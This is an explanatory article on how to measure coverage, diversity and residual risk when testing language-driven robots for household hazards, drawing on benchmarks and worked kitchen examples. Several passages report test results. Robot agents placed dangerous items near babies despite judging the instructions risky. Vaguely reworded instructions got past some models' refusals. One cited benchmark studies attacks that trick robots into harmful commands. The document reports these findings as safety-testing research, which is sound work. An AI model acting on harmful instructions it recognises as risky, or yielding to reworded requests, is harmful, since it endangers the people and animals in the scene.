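# Coverage metrics for hazard testing of language-driven robots

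## Coverage, diversity and residual risk in robot testing

Coverage metrics measure how much of a space of possible situations a set of tests has reached. Software engineers have long used them to judge whether they have tested a program enough, and robotics researchers now apply them to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. The metrics are harder to apply to these robots because they accept almost any sentence in almost any room, and nobody can list everything that people might ask of them. Testers therefore stop long before they run out of dangerous situations, and somebody has to judge what the tests left out.

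### Vision-language-action models and test cases

The model inside a language-driven robot is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a language instruction and outputs robot actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term to Google's RT-2. Developers build a VLA by taking a model already trained on images and text from the web and training it further on robot data. Formally, a VLA is a policy π(A | I, ℓ, q) that assigns probabilities to A, a short sequence of future movements, given the camera images I, the instruction ℓ and the state of the robot's body q.

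That formula does not restrict ℓ. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) replaced an instruction about a bottle of salad dressing with the letters "xxx", and the robot still went for the salad dressing.

A test case is one instruction paired with one scene, run on the robot or in simulation, and a test suite is the set of test cases that testers have run. Zhou and colleagues define a task as a triple (l, e, G), where l is the instruction, e is the environment (the visual surroundings, the objects and their starting layout), and G is a rule that returns 1 if the robot has carried out the instruction and 0 otherwise. They criticize LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, because its test tasks have the same instructions, surroundings and objects as the training tasks and differ only by small changes in the starting layout. Models that score above 90% on LIBERO did far worse when Zhou and colleagues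 moved the objects further. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA and π0, two well-known VLAs, fell to zero, and the newer π0.5 scored 38%.

Hazard testing needs another rule besides G because, under G, a robot that puts bleach in front of a child on request has succeeded. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and harm as including property damage as well as injury. For a language-driven robot, the source is usually a combination of instruction, scene and robot behaviour. A knife in a drawer, for example, is fairly harmless. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter that checks only physical limits, such as collisions, cannot detect that handing someone a knife is dangerous in a given context.

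### Why the space has no natural list

Everyone agrees on what a program's statements are, so they provide a ready list of things to test. Statement coverage is the share of them that the tests execute at least once. In *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software*, Black, Guttman and Okun (2021) ask developers to reach at least 80% coverage of this general kind, but warn that "very high code coverage guarantees little". They give the example of an "if" with no "else", where a test can execute every statement inside the "if" without trying the case in which the condition is false.

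Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a VLA has been tested, because the model performs much the same computation for every command and a single test executes nearly all of its code. The activity inside the network differs between commands, so researchers have tried counting the neurons that a test suite activates. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026), a research agenda for robots and automated vehicles, reports that this neuron coverage is hard to interpret and correlates only weakly with finding defects. It also treats a meaningful definition of coverage for these systems as an unsolved problem.

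That leaves the inputs. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, already observed that all but the most trivial programs have vastly more input combinations than anyone can test. Instructions and scenes are also hard to list in a useful way. One could list every string of up to 200 characters and every image of a given resolution, but nearly all the entries would be noise, and two phrasings of one request could be far apart on the list. Kim and colleagues describe the tasks and contexts of such robots as compositional and effectively unbounded, and conclude that exhaustive specification and testing are infeasible. Testers therefore write a shorter description of the input space and divide the space into cells, where a cell is a class of test cases that they agree to treat as alike.

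### A kitchen with 96 cells

A household robot working in a kitchen is a small example that makes the metrics easier to compare. The kitchen is the most common scene in the hazard data of *EMBGuard* (2026), a project on safety guardrails for robots, and the room where most household accidents happen. The robot's testers describe each test case by four factors.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Object | knife, kettle, bleach, mug |
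| Destination | counter, stove, sink, child's tray |
| Person present | none, adult, child |
| Wording | plain, indirect |

There are 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 96 combinations, each of which is a cell. The hazard to find, bleach placed on the child's tray with a child present, occupies two cells, one for each wording. The plain wording, "put the bleach on the tray", seems like something no parent would ever say. The indirect wording, "leave the cleaning stuff where she's sitting, I'll wipe that down in a minute", is less far-fetched.

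### Coverage

Coverage is the share of a stated set of cells that the test suite has reached:

C = (cells reached) / (cells listed)

*Adaptive Testing for Specification Coverage* (2020), a paper on testing systems against formal specifications, also defines coverage as the number of requirements a test suite meets divided by the number the chosen criterion lists. In one worked example, the same suite scores 60% when the criterion lists the states of a model of the specification and 36% when it lists the transitions between those states.

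Coverage in the kitchen example also depends on what the testers count. Suppose they run 16 test cases, one for each pairing of object and destination, all in plain wording with nobody in the room. Coverage is 16/16, or 100%, if they count only object–destination pairs, and 16/96, or about 17%, if they count every combination on the full list. If they count the 13 individual values in the table, the suite has used ten, so coverage is 77%. All three figures describe the same tests, which include putting bleach on the tray but miss the hazard because no child is present.

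Positions raise the same issue, because a table top has to be divided into cells before they can be counted. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) measures "trajectory coverage", the number of position regions the tests visited divided by the number that are reachable. Its objects start within a rectangle measuring 0.45 by 0.40 units. Squares with sides of 0.05 units would divide this rectangle into 72 cells, and 72 well-placed tests would cover them all. Halving the sides would give 288 cells, and the same tests would cover a quarter of them.

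Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, show how much a reasonable description of the test space can leave out. They combined action templates ("put … on …", "open …") with the objects in one simulated kitchen to get 234 possible instructions. They then selected 90 that together contain every pair of values, a form of k-way coverage, and dropped three that the benchmark already included. The suite was essentially complete for the factors it listed, but those factors did not include wording or object position. When the team tested wording separately, on ten tasks that all four of their VLAs could do as originally phrased, success rates on paraphrased instructions ranged from 48% for OpenVLA to 92% for π0.5.

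### Cells that should not count, and some that should

A list of test objectives can also include some that distort the coverage score. Marcozzi, Bardin and colleagues (2017) studied two kinds in ordinary programs in *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives*. Infeasible objectives, which no input can reach, lower the score however good the tests are. Redundant objectives, which are always reached by any test that reaches some other objective, can raise or lower it. In one example, a single test covers two of four objectives, for 50% coverage, but both are redundant, and coverage is 0% without them. The team's tool removed up to 27% of the objectives in real C code.

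Pruning unreachable cells needs more care in hazard testing than in program code, where it is mostly good practice. If the kitchen simulator has no model of a child, a third of the 96 cells are unreachable and coverage can never exceed 64/96, or 67%. Removing those cells allows a suite that covers every remaining cell to score 100%, but it also removes both hazard cells.

For robots, "infeasible" can also describe an instruction that anyone can give but the robot cannot sensibly carry out. Of the 87 instructions that Darwish and colleagues ran, a language model classed 62 (71%) as infeasible in this sense, 24 as feasible and one as hazardous. No model completed any of the feasible instructions, so removing the infeasible ones would have left the success rate at zero. It would, however, have removed most of the hazards that nobody had asked for. OpenVLA created such hazards in 13 episodes,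 for example by tipping over a wine bottle or leaving a lit stove unattended. Nine of these episodes came from infeasible instructions and four from feasible ones, which are similar rates (9 in 62 and 4 in 24).

The boundary between the classes is also unclear. Human reviewers who had not seen the 87 labels agreed with 74 of them, and most of the disputes were over whether "put X in Y" makes sense when Y is not a container. Truly meaningless inputs do distort the coverage figure, though. If gibberish is added to the kitchen example as a third kind of wording, the list grows to 144 cells, and a tester could claim 33% coverage using only gibberish.

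### Diversity and novelty

Diversity is how much the test cases in a suite differ from one another. Unlike coverage, it isn't measured against a whole that the suite ought to cover. It requires a distance d between test cases and a way to summarise the distances, such as a simple average over all pairs. In the kitchen example, d is the number of factors on which two test cases differ, from 0 to 4.

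Suppose a suite has only two tests. In one, the robot is asked in plain wording to move the mug to the counter with nobody there. In the other, it is asked in indirect wording to move the bleach to the tray with a child present. The tests differ on all four attributes, so diversity, measured as the average distance between tests, is 4, the maximum, while coverage is only 2/96. Running all 96 cells raises coverage to 100% but lowers the average distance to about 2.7, since many of the tests now resemble each other. A diversity score can therefore rank suites of equal size, but it does not measure how many cells remain untested.

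Measured diversity depends on the choice of distance, just as measured coverage depends on the choice of cells. *Test Set Diameter* (2015), a software-testing paper, tries to avoid choosing a distance by using compression. Roughly, if a set of test inputs compresses well together, the inputs share a lot of information and the set is not diverse. The method handles any type of data and scores a whole set at once. But inputs that share a lot of information can differ in how dangerous they are, as with the instructions "put the bleach on the tray" and "put the bread on the tray", which are nearly the same string.

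Novelty belongs to a single test: it is the distance of a new test from earlier ones. The standard formula comes from Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, who used it to guide an evolutionary search:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), for i = 1, …, k

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest neighbours of x among the current candidates and a stored archive of earlier finds. A high ρ means that x lies in a sparsely visited region. Kanwal and colleagues use a similar measure to choose test scenes. They generate a batch of random candidates, measure how far each lies from the nearest scene already run, and run the farthest one. Novelty depends on the order in which tests are run. For example, a plainly worded test with bleach on the tray and a child present has a novelty of 3 by the nearest-test measure if the only earlier test was the mug on the counter, and 0 once somebody has run it.

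It also matters whether the distance compares inputs or behaviours. Kanwal and colleagues compare inputs (the object, its position and its orientation). Lehman and Stanley compare behaviours, which in their maze experiment means where a simulated robot ended up. For VLAs, a test suite with varied inputs can produce much less varied behaviour. In 43 of the 87 episodes with new instructions, OpenVLA carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training, regardless of the instruction.

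### Residual risk

ISO/IEC define risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and residual risk as the risk that remains after protective measures. The guide does not fix how to combine the two. The simplest way is to multiply and add up over everything that happens in use:

R = Σ p(x) · h(x) · s(x)

For each pairing x of instruction and scene, p(x) is how often it occurs in real use, h(x) is the probability that an occurrence leads to harm with all protective measures in place, and s(x) is how severe that harm is. The frequencies p(x) together make up the use distribution. Musa and Ackerman call it the operational profile, meaning the inputs a system receives and their relative frequencies.

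Some invented numbers show how much R differs from a count of cells. Suppose one command in five sends a mug to the counter with nobody around, and the robot breaks one mug in a thousand. If a broken mug has a severity of 1, this situation contributes 0.2 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.0002 to R. Suppose also that one command in 100,000 sends bleach to the tray with a child present, that harm follows one time in ten, and that the harm is 10,000 times as bad as a broken mug. This situation contributes 0.00001 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 0.01, fifty times as much. The coverage figure counts the two situations equally, at two cells out of 96 each.

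Running a test does not change R. R falls when somebody acts on the result, for example by retraining the model or blocking the command. The sum also includes situations missing from the list, and the kitchen example has no cell for a wet floor or a cat. ISO/IEC caution that "safe" means protected from recognized hazards, and that every product keeps some residual risk.

### Three questions for any metric

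The first question to ask about a metric is what its denominator is, including who wrote the list and what they left off or removed. Diversity and novelty scores have no denominator, so they cannot show how much of the space has been tested.

The metric should also track failures, so that a suite with a higher score finds more of them, or more kinds. Only experiments can show whether it does. There is some reason for doubt, because Kanwal and colleagues found more failures when they combined distance with a learned prediction of where the robot would fail than when they used distance alone.

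The last question is whether the metric is weighted by real use. Musa and Ackerman advised selecting tests in proportion to the operational profile, so that the failure rate in testing matches the rate in the field. The two rates no longer match when testers avoid repetition to find faults sooner, as anyone pursuing coverage or novelty does, so Musa and Ackerman apply a correction factor. In their example the factor is two, because they expected the failure rate in operation to be half the rate they had measured. To estimate that factor for a household robot, testers would first have to know what people ask of it and how often.

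## Coverage of hazard lists and of combinations of factors

Public bodies keep records of how people get hurt at home. To list the hazards for a household robot, researchers use these records and safety standards to draw up a hazard taxonomy, which sorts harm into categories such as fire or poisoning. Each category is a cell, and a single test case is enough to reach it. The coverage figure is easy to compute and explain, but how meaningful it is depends on the source of the list and on how little testing is needed to count a category as covered.

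### From accident records to a list

In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how they made the hazard list behind LBJ-Bench, their simulated benchmark of 91 hazardous household scenes for a robot arm at a table. They started from the UK's Housing Health and Safety Rating System, which describes 21 kinds of hazard in dwellings and the causes of each, and ISO/IEC Guide 50, which covers child safety in product standards and sorts the dangers of household products into types. Both consider only injuries to people, so the team added a category for property damage, with items drawn from a survey of home-insurance claims and a survey of household accidents. This gave eight categories with 57 candidate sub-items, each a specific cause of harm, such as "items too close to a heater".

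The benchmark includes only 17 sub-items, in six categories: fire, contact with heat, collisions and falling objects, electricity, poisoning, and property damage. Most of the sub-items the team dropped describe harm that an arm on a table cannot cause, such as storm damage, theft or subsidence. The rest describe harm that the simulator cannot show. It models objects as rigid, without temperature, contents or damage, which rules out gas leaks, chemical burns and clothes catching fire. The team dropped every hygiene sub-item because the simulator cannot show dirt on a surface. The team also merged a few duplicates and postponed one sub-item, liquid spilled on valuables or documents, because no licensed 3D model of cash or legal papers was available.

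Hospital records offer more detail. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) uses the US National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which collects about 500,000 injury reports a year from emergency departments at roughly 100 hospitals. Each report has a short narrative and a diagnostic code. One report, coded as poisoning, describes a three-year-old with a pill in his mouth from his grandmother's pill case. The team evened out the mix of codes in the 2023 reports and used a language model to turn the narratives into scenarios for ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark of safety questions for AI models. The benchmark has 319 text scenarios, 287 video scenarios and 164 images that test whether a model respects the limits of a particular robot. For the images, the team wrote a separate list of eight kinds of limit, inspired by standards for industrial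 robots. The list includes payload, temperature and rules such as not touching plugged-in devices.

The seven risk types in *EMBGuard* also come from NEISS, together with the World Health Organization's classification of diseases and injuries. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that trick robots into accepting harmful commands. A language model first extracted candidate categories from standards for industrial robots. Human experts then removed overly specific ones, merged those that overlapped and added others from news reports and earlier research, which left 18.

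### What full coverage of a shortened list means

A suite that reaches all 17 of Chang and colleagues' sub-items covers 100% of the final list and 30% of the 57 candidates. Neither figure is quite right, because the candidates include hazards that a robot arm cannot cause, such as subsidence, and the final list omits gas leaks, which were removed only because of the simulator's limitations. The arm cannot cause most of the 40 removed sub-items, so at most about 20 of them still belong in the count. A fair denominator would therefore lie between 17 and about 37, and coverage between roughly 46% and 100%.

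Even that range applies only to an arm fixed to a table. Before counting sub-items, Chang and colleagues excluded 15 of the 21 housing hazards, including falls on stairs and on level floors, because these concern the building. That is reasonable for their robot, but a robot that carries a bucket from room to room can easily cause such falls, so anyone reusing the list for it would have to review the excluded hazards again.

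### Where the lists disagree

The table shows which of three lists has a category of its own for each of eight harms.

| Harm | Chang and colleagues | *EMBGuard* | Yeke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped or crushed hand | yes | yes | yes |
| Fire | yes | yes | no |
| Electric shock | yes | yes | no |
| Poisoning by medicine or cleaner | yes | yes | no |
| Slip on a wet floor | no | yes | no |
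| Contamination or infection | no | yes | no |
| Broken household object | yes | no | yes |
| Secret recording of a private scene | no | no | yes |

Only the trapped hand is on all three lists. The hazard from the kitchen example, bleach on a child's tray, counts as poisoning for Chang and colleagues and as chemical or toxic exposure in *EMBGuard*. It doesn't fit naturally into any of Yeke and colleagues' 18 categories. The nearest is terrorism and weaponization, whose example is the misuse of hazardous materials. A test suite could score 100% on those 18 categories without testing for fire, electricity or household poison.

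The lists differ in coverage partly because they serve different purposes. Yeke and colleagues study what an attacker could make a robot do, so they give theft, trespassing and four kinds of privacy violation categories of their own. Merging the lists would fill some of the gaps, but it takes judgement because the lists are organised by different criteria. The NEISS diagnostic codes classify by injury, so a fracture has the same code whatever caused it. Chang and colleagues classify by cause, so they put a hand broken by a closing door and one broken by a falling vase in separate sub-items. Other lists sort test cases by the style of the instruction, without regard to harm.

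### What it takes to tick off a category

Six tests, one per category, would cover all six of Chang and colleagues' categories. If each test belongs to one sub-item, the six tests would cover 35% of the 17 sub-items and make up 7% of the 91 scenes. *EMBGuard* similarly divides its seven types into 24 "risk-inducing patterns", so seven tests that cover every type would cover at most 29% of the patterns.

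Broad categories can hide specific hazards that no benchmark tests. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 benchmarks, mostly for software agents but including three for robots, and concluded that counts of benchmarks per risk overstate how deeply the field has tested each one. For example, seven benchmarks deal mainly with risks to an agent's memory, but none of the 40 benchmarks tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when it condenses a long history to save space, although this has happened in real deployments. The review also found that nobody has validated the benchmarks' results against incident data from real use.

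The choice of test within a category can greatly change the result. Chang and colleagues ran their scenes on eight VLAs and on twelve VLM agents, which are general vision-language models that control the arm by calling motion commands. They sorted the scenes by how much of the danger the original instruction reveals. In "stated" scenes, the instruction itself is clearly harmful, such as "pick up the knife and place it on the baby". In "hidden" scenes, the request is ordinary ("turn on the stove") and only the camera image shows the danger. The VLM agents caused harm in 25% of stated episodes and 50% of hidden ones. All twelve did worse on the hidden scenes, though wording may not explain the whole gap because the two groups contain different scenes. At the same category coverage, testers who use openly harmful instructions will probably find less harm than those who use ordinary ones.

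It also matters whether a test requires the robot to act. *EMBGuard*, ASIMOV-2.0 and *RoboJailBench* mostly show a model an image or a description and grade its answer. When Chang and colleagues asked twelve agents to judge instructions, ten identified more than 87% of the hazardous ones as risky. Only two refused in more than 70% of episodes when they controlled the arm. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest of the OpenAI models in the test, judged 96% of the instructions risky but caused harm in 63% of episodes. A hazard category that a robot has passed only by answering questions is therefore still largely untested.

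Running a robot through every hazard scene also does not guarantee a meaningful test, because a robot that cannot do a task cannot cause the harm that would result from it. OpenVLA ran in all 91 scenes, which is full coverage, and caused harm in 1.1% of episodes. However, it completed none of the 12 safe control scenes, where the same kinds of action put nothing at risk. Its harm rate rose to 11% after it was trained on harmless demonstrations with similar objects, and the same kind of training raised π0.5's harm rate from 19% to 35%. Coverage was the same before and after training, so a coverage figure needs to be reported with the success rate on harmless tasks.

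### Harms that accident records leave out

Hospital reports and insurance claims describe the harm people do to themselves, each other and their belongings, but robots can also hurt people in ways particular to robots. Yeke and colleagues have one category for force and pressure, such as a robot gripping too hard while handing something over, and another for moving fast near someone's face. Both kinds of harm are familiar from factories, which is why the industrial standards were useful, but there is no comparable record for homes. Jindal and colleagues point out that reports of accidents caused by AI in the physical world are scarce, and that waiting for more would mean letting many people be harmed.

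Chang and colleagues' screening removes harms that the robot cannot cause, but no step adds harms that only a robot would cause. The list's main sources are about people, though the team did extend it by hand with scenes involving kittens and puppies. The exception is pet poisoning, which an animal poison centre documents.

Counts of human hospital visits can also mislead testers about which hazards matter most, because they reflect human habits and dexterity. Most adults would hesitate before leaving a medicine bottle within a baby's reach, but the VLM agents refused in only 6.7% of poisoning episodes and caused harm in 61.1%, the worst result of the six categories. They rarely mentioned the danger. Electrical scenes had the lowest harm rate, 8.6%, partly because the agents seldom managed to get the tip of a tool into a socket.

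### Pairs, triples and the kitchen grid

A sub-item such as "contact with hot objects" becomes a test case only when somebody picks an object, a victim and an instruction. Chang and colleagues did this by pairing every source of harm with every victim. Four heat sources (a candle, a burner, a hot pan and hot water) and four victims (a hand, a baby, a kitten and a puppy) gave them 16 scenes. Testers can run every combination of two such factors, but ten factors with four values each have over a million combinations, so testers need a coverage target that requires fewer tests.

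k-way coverage provides one. Testers choose a small number k, list every combination of values that any k factors can take, and count the share that appears in at least one test case. With k = 1 they count single values, with k = 2 pairs, and with k equal to the number of factors they are back at the full list. The saving comes from the fact that one test case contains many small combinations at once. In the kitchen example every test case has four values and therefore six pairs.

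With four objects, four destinations, three options for who is present and two wordings, the number of pairs is

4×4 + 4×3 + 4×2 + 4×3 + 4×2 + 3×2 = 62.

The suite from the previous section, which ran every object to every destination in plain wording with nobody in the room, covers 33 of them, or 53%. A better arrangement of 16 tests covers all 62:

| | Counter | Stove | Sink | Child's tray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
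| **Knife** | adult, plain | nobody, plain | child, indirect | nobody, indirect |
| **Kettle** | nobody, indirect | adult, indirect | nobody, plain | child, plain |
| **Bleach** | child, indirect | nobody, indirect | adult, plain | nobody, plain |
| **Mug** | nobody, plain | child, plain | nobody, indirect | adult, indirect |

Every row and every column includes tests with nobody, an adult and a child present, and tests with each of the two wordings. Each option for who is present also occurs with both wordings. This suite is clearly better than the old one with the same number of tests. For instance, it includes a useful test in which a kettle is on the tray in front of a child.

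The suite still misses the hazard of bleach being put on the tray with a child present, although it contains each pair of those values. One test puts bleach on the tray with nobody there, another moves bleach to the counter with a child present, and a third puts the kettle on the tray with a child present. There are 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 triples of object, destination and person, and 16 tests can cover only 16 of them. If the testers assign "nobody", "adult" and "child" to the grid at random, the chance that a test combines bleach, tray and child is one in three.

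Covering all triples takes at least 48 tests, and 48 well-chosen ones are enough. Those 48 include the hazard, but possibly in only one of its two wordings. Covering every combination of all four factors takes 96 tests, while covering every single value takes four. Small k is appealing mainly because the number of tests needed grows more slowly than the full list as factors are added. If the testers add a fifth factor, a dry or a wet floor, the full list doubles to 192 cells, but 16 tests can still cover every pair.

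### How many factors a hazard needs

Using a small k assumes that failures depend on only a few factors. This assumption is well founded in conventional software, where one or two factors are usually enough to trigger a failure and failures that need many factors at once are rare. For example, a programming error might switch off a safety check whenever the object is bleach and the destination is the tray. Any test with those two values would reveal the error, whoever is in the room, and the 16 tests above would catch it.

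The assumption that failures depend on only a few factors is less safe for language-driven robots, partly for reasons unrelated to neural networks. A robot can do exactly what it is told, with no programming error, and still put bleach in front of a child. The number of factors then depends on the danger itself. One *EMBGuard* example has two factors, since watering a plant is risky when there is a power strip underneath. Chang and colleagues have scenes with three, in which the robot puts a frying pan on a baby and the danger they test for also depends on whether the pan has just come off a lit burner. Findings about programming errors do not limit how many factors a danger can involve.

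Learned models can add interactions between the wording of an instruction and the scene. Chang and colleagues replaced the names of dangerous objects in their instructions with vague descriptions such as "the brown shape". Of the scenes each had refused under the original wording, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon still refused 92% to 100%, while GPT-6 Luna refused 36% and Kimi K3 refused 17%. For those last two, the outcome depended on the wording as well as on what was in the scene. In the kitchen example, such an interaction would involve all four factors, so only the full list of 96 combinations would be sure to include it. Each agent ran each instruction once, so some of the change may be chance. Across all twelve agents, the vague wording raised the harm rate only from 37.5% to 40.5%.

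A learned policy can succeed in one run and fail in the next after a tiny change in the starting position, so testers would have to run each combination several times. For an ordinary program, one run is enough, because the program usually does the same thing every time it gets the same input. The repeated runs add back some of the runs that testers avoided by choosing a small k.

### A logical model of tasks for GR00T

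The kitchen grid treats every combination as possible. But realistic tasks have several steps, and most sequences of steps make no sense. For example, a robot that has just closed the microwave cannot put a plate in it. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) address this in *Validating Generalist Robots with Situation Calculus and STL Falsification* by writing the rules of a small world in situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change facts. They then tested GR00T-N1.5, a humanoid robot controller from NVIDIA, in a simulated kitchen.

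The worked example has four objects: bread, a plate, a microwave and a table. Some facts about them are permanent, such as that the microwave has a door and that bread can go on a plate. The facts that can change are where each object is, whether a door is open and whether an appliance is running. The robot has four operations (put, open, close and turn on), each with rules for when it is possible and what it changes. For example, the robot can open a door only if the door is closed and the appliance is off.

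A task is a short program made of these operations, possibly with conditions ("if the door is closed, open it"). A grammar generates the tasks, and the depth of a task is the number of grammar rules it takes to write it. "Put the bread on the table" takes three rules, one for the operation and one for each object. For each task, the software works backwards from the last step, finding what must be true before each step for the rest of the task to be possible, until it has a condition on the starting state. "Open the microwave, then close it" is possible if the door starts closed and the microwave is off. "Open the microwave, then open it" is impossible from any starting state, so the software discards it.

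What remains are configurations, each of which pairs a task with a starting state from which the robot can complete it. Li and colleagues apply k-way coverage to these, with the facts of the starting state and the grammar rules as factors. They call it constrained k-way coverage, because combinations that break the rules of the world don't count. For the experiments they extended the model to eight objects, which gave these numbers:

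| | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed tasks | 27 | 63 | 583 | 4,279 |
| Tasks that can be accomplished | 25 | 25 | 277 | 345 |
| All configurations | 25 | 25 | 523 | 773 |
| Suite for 1-way coverage | 9 | 9 | 23 | 26 |
| Suite for 2-way coverage | 25 | 25 | 171 | 224 |
| Suite for 3-way coverage | 25 | 25 | 407 | 637 |

At depth 10 the logic removes 92% of the tasks, so testers working from a purely grammatical list would waste most of their effort. There are more configurations than tasks because the robot can often complete the same task from several starting states. The last three rows show how far k-way coverage reduces the number of configurations to run. A suite of 26 configurations covers every single value, and 224, or 29% of the total, cover every pair. Covering every triple takes 637, or 82%, so testers who want that might as well run all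 773. At depth 4, even covering every pair requires all the configurations. The software picks configurations greedily, so somewhat smaller suites may exist, but k-way coverage seems to help little when a space is small or its rules make the factors strongly dependent on each other.

Each configuration still leaves details open, such as where on the table the bread lies. Li and colleagues translate the logic into measurements, so that a door counts as open beyond 80 degrees and an object counts as on another when their surfaces are within a centimetre. They also turn the task into a formula that requires each step to happen within a time limit. The formula gives every run a score for how far it was from breaking the requirement, and a negative score means the robot failed. An optimizer then searches the possible starting positions for one that leads to a negative score, with up to five attempts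 per configuration.

The team ran only the 25 configurations at depth 4. GR00T failed 22 of them, each on the first attempt, and the search found no failure in the other three. In one case it could not pick up an apple to put in a drawer, and in another it could not open the microwave. These are failures to finish a simple task, and the study did not look for harm. The results also provide little evidence about the right value of k. With only three passes in 25, any nine configurations include at least six failures, so the smallest suite in the table would also have revealed the controller's failures. Testing how many factors matter would require a robot that usually succeeds.

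### "Relative completeness" and the ninth object

Li and colleagues say that their method supports a "relative completeness claim" about the variety of scenes and tasks. This means that the suite contains every combination of k values that the model allows, but only for the given objects, facts, operations, grammar and maximum depth. Within those limits, the claim is stronger than a tick next to "fire" or "poisoning" on a hazard list, because a computer can check it and nobody has to judge whether a test was a fair example of its category.

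The claim does not apply outside the limits, and adding a ninth object is enough to exceed them. The facts in the published example cover location, doors, appliances and heating, but not people, pets, spills or sharp edges, so a suite could be complete without including a test with a person in the room. The grammar also writes each task in one standard form, so the model cannot generate the nonsense instruction "xxx" or the paraphrases that OpenVLA failed on. The method does not estimate how many of people's requests fall outside the eight objects.

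The rules can even exclude hazardous tasks from testing. In the worked example, turning on the microwave is possible only if everything inside it is heatable. If somebody added a metal fork to the model and marked it as not heatable, the software would classify every task that starts the microwave with the fork inside as impossible and remove it before testing. People could still ask a real robot to do such a task, and the robot could still start the microwave.

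## Diversity measured in embedding spaces

Lists and grids leave out whatever their writers did not think of. Embeddings let testers compare test cases without first listing hazards. An embedding is a vector, usually of several hundred numbers, that a neural network assigns to a text, an image or a robot state so that similar items lie close together. Testers can embed every instruction in a suite and measure how widely the vectors spread. The measured spread depends on both the formula and the network.

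### Four formulas

Most of the formulas start from the cosine similarity of two vectors a and b:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Subtracting it from 1 gives the cosine distance. The average pairwise distance of n test cases is

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ (1 − sᵢⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 21 measures of this kind and identifies this one as the most common.

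BLEU-based diversity compares words and needs no network. Developers of translation software use BLEU to compare a machine's translation with a human one. It takes the share of one sentence's words that also occur in the other, and then the same share for sequences of two, three and four words. If p₁ to p₄ are the four shares,

BLEU = b · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where b is a penalty that applies when the first sentence is shorter than the second. The diversity of a suite is 1 minus the average BLEU over all pairs. For example, "hand the knife to the adult" and "hand the knife to the child" have five of six words in common, four of five two-word sequences, three of four three-word sequences and two of three four-word sequences. The product is 1/3, so BLEU is 0.76 and the diversity of the pair is 0.24.

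Determinant-based diversity uses an n × n matrix K of all the pairwise similarities, with ones on the diagonal. The determinant of K is the squared volume of the (usually slanted) box that the vectors span. It is 1 if all the vectors are at right angles and 0 if any two are identical. In practice, researchers report log det(K + εI), where I is the identity matrix and ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the logarithm finite when the determinant of K is zero.

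Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took their formula from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy of a population gives its "effective number" of species. They use the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of K/n. These are never negative and add up to 1, so they can serve as shares, each roughly the part of the suite that lies along one independent direction:

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score of a suite of n tests runs from 1, when all the tests are identical, to n, when every pair has a similarity of zero. A score of 4 means the suite is as diverse as four completely dissimilar tests.

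### Ten tests ranked in opposite orders

Suppose suite A has two groups of five identical tests, with zero similarity between the groups. Suite B has ten different tests, and the similarity of any two is 0.5.

In suite A, 25 of the 45 pairs connect the two groups and have distance 1, so the average distance is 25/45, or 0.56. The matrix K/n has two eigenvalues of 0.5, and the rest are zero, so the Vendi score is exp(ln 2) = 2. In suite B, every distance is 0.5. One eigenvalue is 0.55 and the other nine are 0.05, which gives a Vendi score of about 5.3.

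| Measure | Suite A: two groups of five | Suite B: ten at similarity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise distance | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Average distance to nearest neighbour | 0 | 0.50 |
| Determinant of K | 0 | 0.011 |
| Vendi score | 2 | 5.3 |

Eight of the ten tests in suite A are repeats, but average pairwise distance still ranks the suite first because this measure counts the distance between the two distinct tests 25 times. The other measures rank suite B first.

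The average distance also levels off as a suite becomes more varied. For a large suite split evenly among two, four or eight completely dissimilar groups, it is about 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875, while the Vendi score is 2, 4 or 8. The determinant, by contrast, is too sensitive to a single duplicate. Replacing one test in suite B with a copy of another reduces the determinant to zero, but lowers the Vendi score only to 4.9.

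Averages have the same weakness on robot data. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, examined the instructions used to train and test robots. RT-1, a widely used training set, has 577 distinct instructions made from 49 words. ALFRED, a household dataset with more natural language, has about 126,000 made from 2,627 words. Yet the average similarity between pairs of instructions, measured with a language model, was 0.64 in both. The number of independent directions that account for 95% of the variation in the embeddings differed clearly, at 33 for RT-1 and 159 for ALFRED. Like the Vendi score, this number is computed from eigenvalues.

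Su and colleagues tested the measures more systematically. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences with known differences in the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how far apart the topics were. They checked whether each measure put five such sets in the right order. Average pairwise distance did fairly well on simulated vectors, but its correlation with the true order was about half as high on real text, and the team advises against using it. On real text, the Vendi score had an average correlation of 0.77, while graph entropy, which measures how evenly distances are distributed, had the highest at 0.88. Robot test suites are far smaller and have shorter sentences, so this exact ranking may not hold for them.

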